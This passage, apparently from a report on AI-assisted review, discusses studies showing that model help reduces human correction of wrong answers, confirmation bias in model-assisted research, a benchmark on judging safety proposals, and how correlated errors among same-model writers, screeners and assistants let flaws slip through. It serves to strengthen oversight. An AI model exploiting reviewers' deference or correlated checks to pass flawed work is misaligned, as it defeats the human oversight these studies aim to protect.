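AI help also made people worse at correcting the AI. In one version, raters saw up to three possible answers from a model, each with a short explanation. Of every 1,000 items, the model got about 347 wrong. Unaided groups answered 127 of these correctly, while groups with the model's help answered only 71 correctly. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the groups with help agreed with the model more often when it was right. A project that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the drop in corrections.

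Shi and colleagues warn that they didn't design these comparisons to prove that the help caused the drop. Their raters were also paid online workers rather than specialists. Experts might find it easier to reject a wrong suggestion in their own field, but outside it they may do little better than those raters.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

People may appear to oversee an AI system well while mostly deferring to it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the trial by Bowman and colleagues in which people using a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly, and those who sent none did best.

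Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. If someone knows half of the answers and the model is right about 70% of the others, this strategy gives 85% accuracy without the person detecting any of the model's mistakes. It fails as oversight when the questions become too hard for the person. The reanalysis found no such pattern in the trial's other task, on stories that participants didn't have time to read in full.

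In one experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated which of two answers was right, then saw a GPT-4 model's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions from the model. They knew the model was usually right but not always.

The model was right 75% of the time. Participants who had its research suggestions averaged 73%, and those who did not averaged 74%. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, participants did no better than if they had always accepted the model's answer.

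Doing research even made participants more confident in the model's wrong answers. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as support. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants moved towards wrong answers less strongly than towards right ones, so they weren't accepting everything blindly. They were not experts in these subjects, and experts may be less susceptible.

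A reviewer who reads an AI summary before the work itself could make the same mistake, especially if the summary directs their attention to the parts that are sound.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Some reviews have to judge value as well as correctness, as when a funder chooses between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can do this for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

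Models had to pick which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, and most models did little better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match it on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time.

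With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the results don't reliably rank the models. The researchers' preferences may also be wrong. Their estimated agreement before discussion was 53%, and the test leaves out the cases where they remained unsure. A reader of *TASTE* calculated on the forum LessWrong that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had little time to think and couldn't search the web.

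AI has improved quickly at a related skill that is easier to measure. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and measured how much computing the models needed to match an expert's score. Since December 2025, the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. Models can practise this kind of task because an experiment's result shows whether a choice worked. But it may take years to find out whether a safety proposal was worth pursuing, so AI may give reviewers the least help with the judgments that are hardest for people to check.

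### When similar models write, screen and assist

A project might use copies of the same model to write patches, screen them, and help the human reviewer. A patch would seem to have passed three checks, but they would be far from independent. If the first copy left a flaw in the patch partly because it failed to detect it, the other copies are likely to miss the flaw for the same reason.

The cost depends on how closely the checkers' mistakes are related. If two checkers each miss a share p of the flaws and their misses have a correlation of φ, the share that both miss is

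p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each missed 20% of flaws and their misses were independent, 4% of flaws would get past both. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models from different companies, and 0.41 between those of people and a model. If the same correlations applied here, 13.6% of flaws would get past two models, and 10.6% would get past a model and an unaided person. Adding a person would therefore catch more flaws than adding a second model, but much of that advantage could disappear if the person relied on the first model's help.

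Projects can preserve some independence by showing reviewers the AI's evidence but not its verdict, or by choosing a screening tool from a different developer. They can also ask people to judge an item before seeing any AI advice. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which this reduced overreliance. Recchia's participants also gave an estimate first, but they still became more confident in wrong answers.

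To test the whole arrangement, the organiser could take a random sample of the items that the screen and the assisted reviewers had approved and give it to experts who worked without AI. Any serious flaw these experts found would be one that the earlier checks had missed. The organiser would have to trust the experts not to use AI in private, and more than a fifth of the ICML reviewers who were banned from using AI admitted using it anyway.

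The experts could also miss the same flaws as the models. Planting errors that the models are known to overlook would show how often the experts catch them. But the test can include only kinds of error that someone has already discovered, so it can't measure how well the experts catch the rest.
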